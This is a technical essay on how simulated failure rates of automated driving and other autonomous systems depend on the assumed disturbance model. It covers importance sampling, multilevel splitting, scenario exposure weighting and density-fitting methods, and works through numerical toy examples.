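# How simulated failure rates of autonomous agents depend on the assumed disturbance model

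## What a simulated failure rate is relative to

A simulated failure rate is an estimate of how often an autonomous agent, such as a self-driving car or an aircraft collision-avoidance system, will fail in use. Engineers obtain it by running the agent many times in a computer model of its surroundings. Simulation lets them test many near-collisions without hurting anyone, whereas real-world testing can be too dangerous while a system is still in development, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Another alternative, formal verification, proves mathematically that a system can never break a stated rule, but it often has difficulty scaling to systems this complex.

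A simulation can estimate a driving agent's failure rate only after someone has decided how often other drivers cut in, how hard they brake and how much the sensors misjudge distances. Those decisions define a probability distribution, and the estimated failure rate describes the agent under that distribution. A slight change to the distribution can change the rate of a rare failure by a factor of ten, even if the agent stays the same.

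### Failure probability

The system under test is the agent whose failure rate is being estimated. A disturbance is anything random that the agent does not control, such as another driver's braking, an error in a measured distance, or rain. Each simulated episode contains a sequence of disturbances, x, with one or more per time step. Corso and colleagues hold the system and its environment fixed, so x alone determines the trajectory that the simulator returns. The failure set A contains every x whose trajectory breaks the safety rule.

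The nominal model p(x) is the distribution over disturbances that the analyst assumes to describe real operation. The failure probability is the share of p that falls inside A:

P(A) = ∫ 1[x ∈ A] p(x) dx

where 1[x ∈ A] equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This is a probability per episode. A failure rate per mile or per hour also needs the exposure, meaning how often that type of episode comes up in real operation.

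The integral is a weighted average, and the weights come from p. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a simple example. An image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both figures are correct for their test sets. At the ratio Wiesbrock gives for Germany, four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%, and either tester could have reached that figure by reweighting the results.

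### Estimating it when failures are rare

In a toy problem with a known answer, a single disturbance x has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the system fails whenever x exceeds 5. The failure probability is then 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about one episode in 3.5 million.

Crude Monte Carlo draws N disturbances from p, runs the simulator on each and estimates P(A) as the fraction of runs that fail. The estimate's relative standard error is about 1/√(N·P(A)), so getting it down to 10% takes about 350 million episodes in the toy problem. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) point out in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that the method may need billions of runs when the failure probability is near 10⁻⁹.

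Importance sampling draws from a different distribution q, under which failures are common, and weights each failing sample by its likelihood ratio, w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The estimate is the sum of those weights divided by N. In the toy problem, a convenient q is a normal distribution centred on 5. Half the draws then fail, but each has a small weight, about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ for a draw at exactly 5. Ten thousand draws give a relative standard error of 2.4%, which crude Monte Carlo would need about six billion draws to match.

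For an episode with many time steps, the likelihood ratio is a product with one factor per step. Delecki and colleagues write out the probability of a whole trajectory under p and under q and show that the terms for the vehicle dynamics, the sensor model and the system's decisions appear in both and cancel. Each remaining factor is the nominal probability of a disturbance divided by its probability under q. The nominal model therefore enters the estimate only through the numerators, which the analyst supplies.

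Multilevel splitting does not use q. It needs a score for how close an episode came to failure, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles, and it breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. In the toy problem the score is x itself. One draw in ten exceeds 1.28, and one in ten of those exceeds 2.33. The levels 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75 each keep a tenth of the draws that passed the level before, and 28.7% of the draws above 4.75 exceed 5. The probability of exceeding 5 is therefore 0.1⁶ × 0.287 = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, and none of the factors is hard to estimate. In the version that Corso and colleagues describe, the algorithm discards the samples that miss a level, copies the survivors to restore the original number of samples, and perturbs the copies at random before the next level. For processes that unfold in time, *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*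 (2018) studies a variant that removes the trajectory that came least close to failure, copies another up to the point where it passed the removed trajectory's best score, and simulates a new ending from there. The new ending follows the probability law of the original process, which is again the nominal model.

### Unbiased under p

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the quantity it targets. Importance sampling is unbiased provided that q gives some probability to every failure that p allows, but its target is P(A) computed with p. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) makes this explicit by describing an "unbiased estimate under the nominal distribution". Popular accounts are less precise. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, says that each weight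 reflects how likely a scenario would have been under "the true nominal operating conditions". That phrase conflates the assumed distribution with the one the system will encounter in operation.

Benchmarks of these methods also depend on the assumed disturbance model. Delecki and colleagues tested their importance sampler on four simulated systems, including a pedestrian crossing and the ground-collision avoidance of an F-16 fighter. Its average error was 6% or less on each, with 50,000 samples per trial. They measured the error against a reference value from ten million crude Monte Carlo samples drawn from the same nominal model. An older method, whose proposal distribution covered only one of the two directions in which a simulated pendulum can fall, underestimated the failure rate by 54%. The comparison is good evidence of how accurately an algorithm computes the failure probability under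 a given disturbance model, but it doesn't test whether that model is realistic.

The total error of an estimate therefore splits in two:

estimate − true probability = (estimate − P(A) under p) + (P(A) under p − true probability)

The first bracketed term is simulation uncertainty, which shrinks towards zero with more runs. The other term does not depend on N, so more runs do not reduce it. The toy problem shows how large this term can get when the real disturbances are normal with mean 0, as assumed, and only their standard deviation differs from the assumed value of 1.

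| True standard deviation | True failure probability | Ratio to the nominal figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.25 |
| 1.00 (as assumed) | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| 1.05 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 |
| 1.10 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.6 |

Suppose the true parameter value is 1.05. Ten thousand importance samples from the nominal model give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.73 to 3.00 × 10⁻⁷, and a million samples narrow it to 2.85 to 2.88 × 10⁻⁷. Both intervals miss the true failure rate by a factor of more than three. An analyst can widen the interval to include the error of fitting p, or compute a worst case over a range of possible models, but both take extra work that more simulation can't replace.

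The error is so large because failures are rare. The normal density at a threshold t contains the factor exp(−t²/2σ²), so the effect of a small change in the standard deviation σ grows with the square of t. The lower a system's simulated failure rate, the more that rate depends on the details of p. If failure began at 2 instead of 5, a standard deviation 10% larger would raise the failure probability from 2.3% to 3.5%, a factor of only 1.5.

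### Four ways the nominal model can be wrong

Reliability engineers call variability in the world aleatory uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. The nominal model describes variability, but people build it from limited knowledge. Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from historical data, so their model of the randomness also carries epistemic uncertainty. According to *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments*, the ignorance can concern a model's "parameters, variables, structure or form". For a nominal model, that means poorly estimated parameters, missing variables or the wrong distributional form. A nominal model can also become outdated, for example when traffic changes from one year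 to the next.

The table shows the effect of poorly estimated parameters, which can result even from careful work. A standard deviation estimated from 200 independent normal observations has a standard error of about 5%, so a dataset of that size cannot reliably distinguish the row for 1.00 from the row for 1.05.

Assuming the wrong shape of distribution can distort a simulated failure rate far more, and checking the mean and variance will not reveal the error. *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026), a paper on controllers that have to tolerate a misjudged disturbance model, separates errors in shape from errors in mean and covariance in its experiments. It sets the true mean and covariance at increasing distances from their assumed values, and at each distance it tests four distributions that share that mean and covariance: Gaussian,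 Student-t with five degrees of freedom, Laplace and a two-humped mixture. In the toy problem, if that Student-t replaces the normal distribution while the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation at exactly 1, the probability of exceeding 5 becomes 6.6 × 10⁻⁴, about 2,300 times the nominal figure. With a Laplace distribution it is 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 1,500 times the nominal figure.

Someone with a reasonable amount of data might well notice that a Laplace distribution is not normal. A subtler case comes from *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017), a paper on a form of splitting common in structural engineering. One of its variables follows the standard normal distribution up to 3.5 and, beyond that, a Pareto distribution, whose tail falls off only as a power of x. If the toy problem uses such a variable, with a Pareto tail that joins the normal density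 without a jump, the failure probability is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, 7.5 times the nominal figure. Only one draw in 4,300 lands beyond 3.5, so a dataset of a thousand observations will usually contain no values from the region where the two models differ.

In *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, Huang, Lam and Liu (2024) observe that most work on rare events has focused on efficient computation and assumed an accurate model, although errors in the inputs can make the result "erroneous or even meaningless". They study the probability that a sum of n independent terms exceeds a high level when the analyst cuts off each term's distribution at some point, which is roughly what happens when one samples only from recorded data. If the terms have heavy tails, the sum usually crosses the level because a single term is enormous, so a cut-off that excludes such a term removes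 almost all of the probability. If the tails are light, many terms each contribute a little, and a cut-off that grows only with the logarithm of n is typically enough. This is somewhat reassuring for systems that fail through an accumulation of small errors, but not for the toy problem, which has a light tail and only one term. Any cut-off below 5 there gives a failure probability of exactly zero.

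Missing variables are harder to notice because the variables in the model may be modelled perfectly. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, test a commercial truck planner by disturbing the perceived position of the nearest vehicle, and leave errors in heading and velocity to future work. In the toy problem, suppose that failure depends on the sum of x and an unmodelled, independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.46. The sum has a standard deviation of 1.1, and the failure probability is 9.6 times the nominal figure. Studying x more closely would not reveal the missing error.

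A disturbance model that was accurate when its data were collected can become inaccurate as the disturbances change. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) simulates a system pushed off course at random. The size of each push is drawn from either a lower or an upper range, and the probability of drawing from the upper range follows a sine wave over time that is not given to the controller. Recordings from the low part of the wave would contain hardly any large pushes. Even a model with the right long-run average can underestimate the failure rate. Suppose the standard deviation in the toy problem spends half its time at 0.9 and half at 1.1. Its average is 1, as assumed, but the failure probability is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, nearly five times the nominal figure, because the periods at 1.1 raise the probability far more than the periods at 0.9 lower it.

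### Where the nominal model comes from in practice

Corso and colleagues say that the disturbance model can come from expert knowledge or from data. In papers about validation algorithms, it often has only a weak basis in either.

*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) simulates a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Each time step has six disturbances, drawn from independent Gaussians with mean zero: errors in the pedestrian's perceived position and velocity, and the pedestrian's own acceleration, each in two directions. The sensor errors have a variance of 0.1, one of several values "chosen to reflect relatively small sensor noise". Under this model, 0.05% of crude Monte Carlo runs ended in a collision. That rate therefore depends on a judgement about how noisy sensors are in general.

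*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) simulates two vehicles at an intersection. Their starting distances and speeds come from uniform ranges, which make every value between two limits equally likely and everything outside impossible. Sensor noise is Gaussian and independent of the starting state, so a distant vehicle is no harder to measure than a near one. The study used about 8 × 10⁸ runs over three weeks to collect examples of failure, but the paper cites no traffic data for the ranges and no sensor data for the noise. In a separate test of 130,000 runs per planner, a standard car-following controller failed at a rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ and the new planner at 0.85 × 10⁻⁴. Both planners faced the same nominal model, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either rate alone, but it still holds only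 for this mix of starting positions and errors.

Warner and colleagues are the most explicit about the choice. They write that real sensors have complex, skewed noise that is specific to the hardware and takes a lot of work to characterise, so they treat p as an upper bound that a sensor specification might impose rather than measuring the noise. This p is a zero-mean Gaussian whose standard deviation is 1 plus 2% of the longitudinal distance, and 0.2 plus 0.625% of the lateral distance. They argue that a sensor meeting the specification should be at least as safe as the simulation. Two thousand crude Monte Carlo runs of the truck planner produced no collision, which by itself is compatible with a failure probability of up to about 0.15% under that noise.

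The upper-bound argument works if the specification limits how often errors of every size occur. A limit on the standard deviation alone is not enough, and the argument can fail when the noise is skewed. In the toy problem, a Laplace-distributed error with half the permitted standard deviation exceeds 5 with probability 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, slightly more often than the Gaussian that is supposed to bound it.

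These papers set out to find failures or compare algorithms, and a rough p is good enough for that, but readers go wrong when they treat the resulting failure rate as a property of the vehicle. Structural engineers, who have computed small failure probabilities for much longer, restrict the choice of p by convention. Under the Joint Committee on Structural Safety's model code, in *Reliability*, engineers should calculate failure probability from standardised types of distribution and test any other choice against a representative set of observations. The convention does not make the standard distributions correct, but it keeps two engineers from reporting different figures for the same beam just because each chose the tail they preferred.

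## Choosing the scenarios and weighting them by real-world frequency

A nominal model for a whole hour of driving would have to cover every road, road user and change of weather in that hour, and nearly all the simulated hours would be uneventful. Testers therefore usually divide driving into types of situation, such as another car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out, estimate a failure probability for each type, and weight it by how often that type occurs in real driving.

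### From scenario categories to a rate

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) describes scenarios at three levels, which come from the German research project PEGASUS. A functional scenario is written in words, such as "a car in the next lane cuts in". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, such as the gap between the two cars and their relative speed, and gives each a range. A concrete scenario fixes a value for every parameter, so a simulator can run it.

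For each category c, let x be the parameters and f_c(x) their probability density, given that the situation occurs. Let e_c be the exposure, in occurrences per hour. Then:

failure rate per hour = Σ_c e_c ∫ P(fail | x) f_c(x) dx

P(fail | x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because sensor errors and the other driver's step-by-step behaviour still vary when x is fixed. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) also multiplies by crash severity to measure risk instead of counting failures.

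For situations that last for a while, such as heavy rain, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) multiplies the share of driving time spent in the situation by the hourly rate of hazardous behaviour during it. If it rains heavily for 1% of driving time and the system fails 10⁻⁴ times per hour of heavy rain, heavy rain contributes 10⁻⁶ failures per hour of driving.

Myers and Saigol use the same arithmetic in reverse. A regulator sets a tolerable failure rate λ for each functional scenario. If that scenario has exposure e, the system may fail in at most a proportion λ/e of its concrete scenarios. This limit depends on how finely the tester divides the functional scenarios. If the tester splits cut-ins into equally common left and right versions, each has half the exposure but is still allowed the full rate λ, so the permitted proportion of failures doubles, and so does the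 total tolerated failure rate from cut-ins.

### An example in which exposure reverses a ranking

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two driving systems face only cut-ins and pedestrian crossings.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability per cut-in | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Failure probability per crossing | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Failures per hour with 2 cut-ins and 0.5 crossings | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
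| Failures per hour with 2 cut-ins and 1 crossing | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |

System A is safer at the original exposures, but B is safer if crossings double. The ranking flips when there are fewer than three cut-ins per crossing. With cut-ins fixed at 2 an hour, the threshold is 0.67 crossings an hour, so underestimating crossings by a quarter is enough to pick the wrong system. A tester who ran equal numbers of each scenario and averaged the results would get 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ for A and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for B, and conclude that B is more than twice as safe.

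### Counting exposure in recorded driving

de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, count exposure by searching recordings of real driving. Software first attaches tags to each road user, for activities such as braking or changing lane and for states such as "leading vehicle", each with a start and an end time. A search for a particular combination of tags then finds every instance of a category.

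de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, provide numbers for such a count. Twenty people drove a prescribed route, mostly on highways, for a total of 63 hours. The recordings contained 1,150 cases of a leading vehicle slowing down and 289 cut-ins, or 18.3 and 4.6 per hour. If encounters were independent, the standard errors would be about 3% and 6%. They are probably larger, since encounters on the same route with the same drivers resemble one another, and no standard error covers the difference between that route and the roads where a system will operate.

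The frequencies of rarer categories are harder to estimate. In the illustrative example, 63 hours of recording would contain about 32 pedestrian crossings, giving a 95% interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.67 crossings per hour. The ranking of A and B flips at the upper end of this interval.

The exposure and the density also have to use the same definition of the category. In the 63 hours, the average slowing event was gentle, with a deceleration of about 0.4 m/s² at the start and about 0.8 m/s² at the end. *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly 18 million records from Mercedes-Benz customers' cars, which send a report only when an assistance system detects a critical situation. An analyst who multiplied a density estimated from those reports by 18.3 slowing events per hour would treat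 ordinary slowing as near-emergency braking and greatly overestimate the failure rate. The matching exposure is the number of such reports per hour of driving.

### Fitting the density within a category

The simplest approach is to estimate each parameter's distribution separately and multiply them, which assumes that the parameters are independent. The most direct alternative is to count how often each combination of values occurs. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) uses 414,770 cut-ins from a University of Michigan programme to estimate the joint distribution of the distance between the cars and its rate of change over 3,420 combinations, an average of about 121 cut-ins per combination. A third parameter with 50 possible values would reduce the average to 2.4, and the combinations that cause crashes are much rarer than average.

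With more parameters, analysts need a method that estimates the probability density between observations. A Gaussian mixture adds up several multivariate normal distributions with different centres and shapes. With enough components it can approximate almost any continuous density, but with only a few it tends to blur sharp features and heavy tails. Kernel density estimation places a small bump, usually a normal density, on every observation and averages the bumps. Its main setting is the bandwidth h, the width of each bump.

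A copula separates the behaviour of each parameter from the dependence between them. By a theorem of Sklar from 1959, any joint density can be written as

f(x₁, …, x_d) = f₁(x₁) × … × f_d(x_d) × c(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

where f_j is the density of parameter j alone, F_j is its cumulative distribution and c is the copula density. If the parameters are independent, c equals 1 everywhere. A Gaussian copula takes c from a multivariate normal distribution, so it is quick to fit but allows only a simple, symmetric kind of dependence. Lotto, Nagler and Radic (2022), in *Modeling Stochastic Data Using Copulas For Application in Validation of Autonomous Driving*, use a vine copula instead, which builds the dependence out of many two-parameter copulas, each of which can have a different form.

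Reichenbächer and colleagues compared a Gaussian mixture, a Gaussian copula and a hybrid that takes its copula from a Gaussian mixture. They gave the plain mixture enough components that it used about as much computing time as the hybrid. A higher log-likelihood means the model gives the recorded scenarios more probability density, and a lower Sinkhorn distance means the simulated scenarios need less shifting to match the recorded ones.

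| Model | Emergency braking: log-likelihood | Emergency braking: distance | Sudden deceleration: log-likelihood | Sudden deceleration: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | −6.86 | 0.542 | −9.37 | 1.65 |
| Gaussian copula | −7.17 | 0.511 | −12.03 | 11.8 |
| Mixture copula | −6.79 | 0.436 | −9.62 | 1.69 |

The single Gaussian copula fits sudden deceleration poorly. Its log-likelihood is 2.66 below the mixture's, so its density is about 14 times lower in a typical recorded case. The other two models are close to each other. Both scores average over all the recorded scenarios, but estimating a failure rate requires an accurate density in the small region where the system crashes.

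### Normalizing flows against kernel estimates

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, carried such a comparison through to a collision probability. A normalizing flow is a neural network that bends a standard normal distribution into the shape of the data through a series of reversible steps. Because every step is reversible, the density at any point can be calculated exactly.

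The data were 2,916 cut-ins from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. Four parameters described each cut-in: the speed of each vehicle, the sideways speed of the one cutting in, and the initial distance between them. The researchers fitted both methods to between 10% and 100% of the data and repeated the experiment 50 times at each size. The system under test was a driver model that brakes gently at first and harder as the risk of a rear-end collision grows. Each estimate used 10,000 crude Monte Carlo runs to find the dangerous region and 10,000 importance samples concentrated there.

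On cut-ins held back from fitting, the flow scored clearly better than the kernel estimate once it had more than 30% of the data. The researchers then scored only the extreme held-back cut-ins, those where none of the others was higher on all four parameters or none was lower on all four. On these, the kernel estimate scored better with 40% of the data or less, and the two scored about the same with more.

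The collision probability was roughly 40 times higher with the kernel estimate than with the flow. No true value was available for comparison, so it is unclear which is closer. Repeating the kernel calculation on the full data gave almost the same answer every time, because the fit involves no randomness and the simulation adds little. An analyst who tried only the kernel method would have seen a very stable result and had no reason to suspect that another reasonable method gives a probability roughly 40 times lower.

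Part of the gap is predictable, because a normal kernel of bandwidth h adds h² to the variance of the data. Suppose the parameters are normal with standard deviation 1, and failure begins at 5, as in the previous section's toy problem. A common rule of thumb gives h ≈ 0.35 for 2,916 observations of four parameters. Smoothing then raises the standard deviation to 1.06 and multiplies the failure probability by about four. With 292 observations, h is about 0.47 and the failure probability is multiplied by about ten. This agrees with the study's finding that the kernel-based collision probability falls as the data grow, but smoothing explains only part of the 40-fold gap. The flow may also give the tails too little probability, as the 2025 study acknowledges.

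The flow took 95 seconds to fit and the kernel estimate took 1.6 seconds. Both times are very short compared with the simulations, so it is worth fitting both and reporting the difference between their failure rates. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by refitting the density to resampled data, don't capture this difference because they cover only the uncertainty within each method.

de Gelder and Op den Camp offer another option for the tail. Extreme value theory shows that, under mild conditions, the amounts by which a parameter exceeds a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the density looks like. An analyst can fit its two parameters to the largest observations alone. This is straightforward for one scenario parameter and much less so for several, because there is then no single way to rank scenarios from least to most extreme.

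### Ignoring dependence, or using uniform ranges

Lotto and colleagues measured how strongly traffic parameters depend on each other at a roundabout near Aachen, using 22 drone recordings of about 20 minutes each. The number of cars within 10 metres had a rank correlation of −0.79 with the distance to the nearest car and −0.45 with speed. (A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two quantities rise and fall together.) A model that treated these parameters as independent would generate too many crowded roundabouts with fast traffic. The recordings contain no accidents, so they can't show how much this would change a crash rate.

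An extension of the toy problem illustrates how much correlation between parameters can change the failure probability, even when each parameter's own distribution stays the same. Suppose that two standard normal parameters cause a failure when their sum exceeds 7.07. If they are independent, the failure probability is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, the same as in the original problem. If their correlation is 0.5, the probability is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, or 78 times higher. If their correlation is −0.5, the probability is 7.7 × 10⁻¹³.

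Uniform ranges cause a different error, because the estimated failure probability depends almost entirely on where the tester ends the range. If x in the original toy problem is uniform between −6 and 6, the failure probability is 8.3%. It is 19% if the range is −8 to 8, and zero if the range is −5 to 5.

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) defends a related approach of measuring the volume of dangerous scenarios without weighting them by probability. It presents a theorem that the two methods give approximately the same result when comparing highly automated vehicles. That can hold only if the vehicles' dangerous regions lie where scenarios are about equally common. Suppose one system fails when x is above 5 and another when x is between 4 and 4.5. On a uniform range from −6 to 6, the second has half the dangerous volume of the first, but under the normal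 distribution it fails about 100 times as often.

### Measuring how representative the scenarios are

Representativeness metrics compare a set of test scenarios with real traffic. The metric in the 2022 study by de Gelder and colleagues uses the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. It measures the distance from generated scenarios to recorded ones that were held back from fitting, and adds a penalty if the generated scenarios are closer to the recordings used for fitting than to those held back. Without the penalty, replaying the fitting data would score well.

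For slowing lead vehicles, a joint kernel density scored 0.84 and independent densities 0.99, where lower is better. For cut-ins, assuming independence made no real difference (1.30 against 1.28). This is a mild test of independence, because the researchers had first transformed the parameters to be uncorrelated. The choice of parameters mattered more. The joint kernel density scored 2.65 when the researchers described the lead vehicle's speed by a fixed sine-shaped curve.

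In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) account for uncertainty in the real-world frequencies. They divide driving into 32 combinations of weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed, and combine observed counts with a prior guess whose strength can vary over a range. This gives an interval for the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.

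The paper's worked example has 1,600 scenarios that deliberately oversample bad weather, night driving and other hard conditions, yet the reported distance is only 0.001 to 0.005. Calculating it directly from the example's baseline frequencies and oversampling factors gives about 0.11. The published distances grow with the strength of the prior exactly as they would if the test scenarios' own counts had been used as the observations of real traffic, which would explain why they are so small. The paper does list data shared between the test scenarios and real traffic as a problem for future work.

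Even a correct distance of 0.005 would barely constrain the rate of rare failures. Two distributions that close can still differ by 0.005 in the probability of a crash, so if the estimate is 10⁻⁶, the true value could be 5,000 times higher. Oversampling hard conditions, on the other hand, does no harm to a failure rate after reweighting. The metrics are most useful for catching a scenario set or fitted density that is clearly wrong.

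### Missing and overlapping categories

An unlisted category adds nothing to the sum, which amounts to assuming that the system never fails in it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a method for calculating the probability that a scenario type of a given frequency has not yet appeared in the data. If occurrences are independent and average r per hour, that probability is exp(−rT) after T hours. A situation that arises once in 1,000 hours has a 94% chance of not appearing in 63 hours of recordings. If system A failed in 1% of such situations, they would add 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, more than the 7 × 10⁻⁶ from cut-ins and crossings together.

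This is hard to rule out by making the list longer. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* and knew of no method that completely defines the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. A category can also be on the list without the detail that makes it dangerous. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a sheet of ice falling from a truck, which a simulation may omit even if it models following a truck very well. They also criticise an earlier risk estimate that simulated two such triggering conditions but left out how often those conditions occur.

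Overlap between categories is easier to fix. De Gelder and Op den Camp assume that every scenario belongs to one or more categories, so a car that cuts in and then brakes can count as both a cut-in and a slowing lead vehicle. If the simulations for both categories include the whole manoeuvre, the summed failure rate counts its failures twice. If each includes only its own part, the sum leaves out the combination, which is probably more dangerous than either part alone. Giving the combination its own category and removing those cases from the other two counts solves both problems.

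### Exposure that depends on the system

The formula treats exposure as a property of the road, but Putze and colleagues point out that exposure also depends on the driving system. A system that leaves a long gap to the car in front gives other drivers more room to cut in. Suppose that in the illustrative example A leaves a long gap and B does not. If A encounters more than 3.5 cut-ins an hour as a result, B is safer, even though A still handles each cut-in four times as well.

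Driving style changes the density too. The driver of the car under test partly controls two of the four cut-in parameters in the 2025 comparison by de Gelder and colleagues: the car's speed and its distance from the other vehicle. In the recordings, that driver was human. A more cautious system would meet cut-ins at lower speeds and longer distances, so the human-based density could overestimate its failure probability per cut-in, while the human-based exposure could underestimate how many cut-ins it meets. There is no reason to expect these opposite errors to cancel. Recordings of the system's own test drives avoid both errors, at least until a software update changes how it drives.

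## Fitting models of other road users to driving logs

A scenario's parameters describe how an encounter begins, such as the gap and the closing speed when another car cuts in. A simulator also needs a rule for what the other driver does next, which testers fit to recordings of real driving. In 2016 this rule could have four parameters estimated from 1.3 million miles of data, while today it is often a neural network with millions of parameters. In both cases, crashes and near-crashes are very rare in the recordings.

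### A few variables with fitted distributions

Researchers at the University of Michigan used simple models in a series of papers on "accelerated evaluation", their name for estimating a vehicle's crash rate by importance sampling from a fitted traffic model. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) models cars that cut in ahead of the vehicle under test. The data came from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, which recorded everyday driving around Ann Arbor. In that programme, 98 sedans carried equipment that measured the distance to the vehicle in front. The recordings contained 403,581 lane changes, and the researchers kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing.

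Three random variables describe each cut-in at the moment the car crosses the lane marking: its speed v, the gap R to the car behind, and the time to collision T, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The model uses the recorded histogram for v, a Pareto distribution for 1/R, chosen after comparing 17 types, and an exponential distribution for 1/T, with a mean that depends on v. Taking reciprocals puts the dangerous cases in the upper tail. The model assumes that R and T are independent once v is known, and that the car cutting in then holds its speed.

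A Pareto distribution fitted 1/T about as well as an exponential. Their scores on the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters, differed by 0.23%, and the researchers chose the exponential "for simplicity". But the difference may be substantial, because the criterion adds up over observations. Statisticians usually treat a gap of 10 points as strong evidence, and 0.23% of a score built from tens of thousands of cut-ins can be hundreds of points. The choice of distribution matters most in the tail. If failure began at 15 times the mean, an exponential distribution would give it a probability of 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. A Pareto distribution with the same mean and a shape parameter of only 0.05 (zero would make it exponential) would give 8.8 × 10⁻⁶, almost 30 times as much.

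Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, modelled a lead vehicle over a whole episode, using 163,332 car-following events from the same programme. The lead vehicle's acceleration a at each step depends on its acceleration and speed v one step earlier:

a(k+1) = h₀ + h₁a(k) + h₂v(k) + u(k)

where u is a normally distributed error, drawn independently at every step. The fitted h₁ is 0.85 and the standard deviation of u is 0.39 m/s², with steps of 0.3 seconds. Together with h₀ and h₂, that makes four numbers for all the randomness in the lead driver's behaviour.

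With these numbers, the lead car's modelled acceleration has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.75 m/s². Emergency braking at 6 m/s² is then eight standard deviations from the mean, and the model produces it about once in ten million years of driving. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) likewise found that normally distributed behaviour noise gives crash rates well below real ones.

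The error's normal distribution also affects how simulated crashes happen. Because the distribution has light tails, crashes usually result from many moderate errors rather than one very large one. In the study's example, the lead car speeds up and slows down repeatedly. The automated car accelerates to catch up and overshoots just as the lead car brakes hard. A model with heavier tails would produce more crashes from a single sudden stop, which might change which automated car appears safer.

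### What the speed-ups measure

Both studies reported how much simulation they saved. A conflict here means the two vehicles come within about 30 feet of each other. Each entry is the effort needed for an 80% confidence interval of plus or minus 20%.

| Event | Ordinary simulation | Importance sampling | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in: conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 |
| Cut-in: crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 |
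| Cut-in: injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 |
| Car-following: conflict | 1.07 million runs | 3,260 runs | 328 |
| Car-following: crash | 430 million runs | 3,840 runs | 112,000 |
| Car-following: injury | 420 million runs | 3,100 runs | 135,000 |

These ratios compare two ways of simulating the same fitted model, so they don't measure how well the model fits real traffic. Ordinary simulation needs about 41 crashes to reach the stated precision, which takes 41/P runs, where P is the crash probability under the model. Importance sampling took between 3,100 and 3,840 runs for each of the three car-following events, although conflicts were about 400 times as common as crashes. The speed-up is therefore roughly proportional to 1/P. A lead-car model that made crashes ten times rarer, for instance by making hard braking too rare, would have raised the reported speed-up for crashes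 to about a million.

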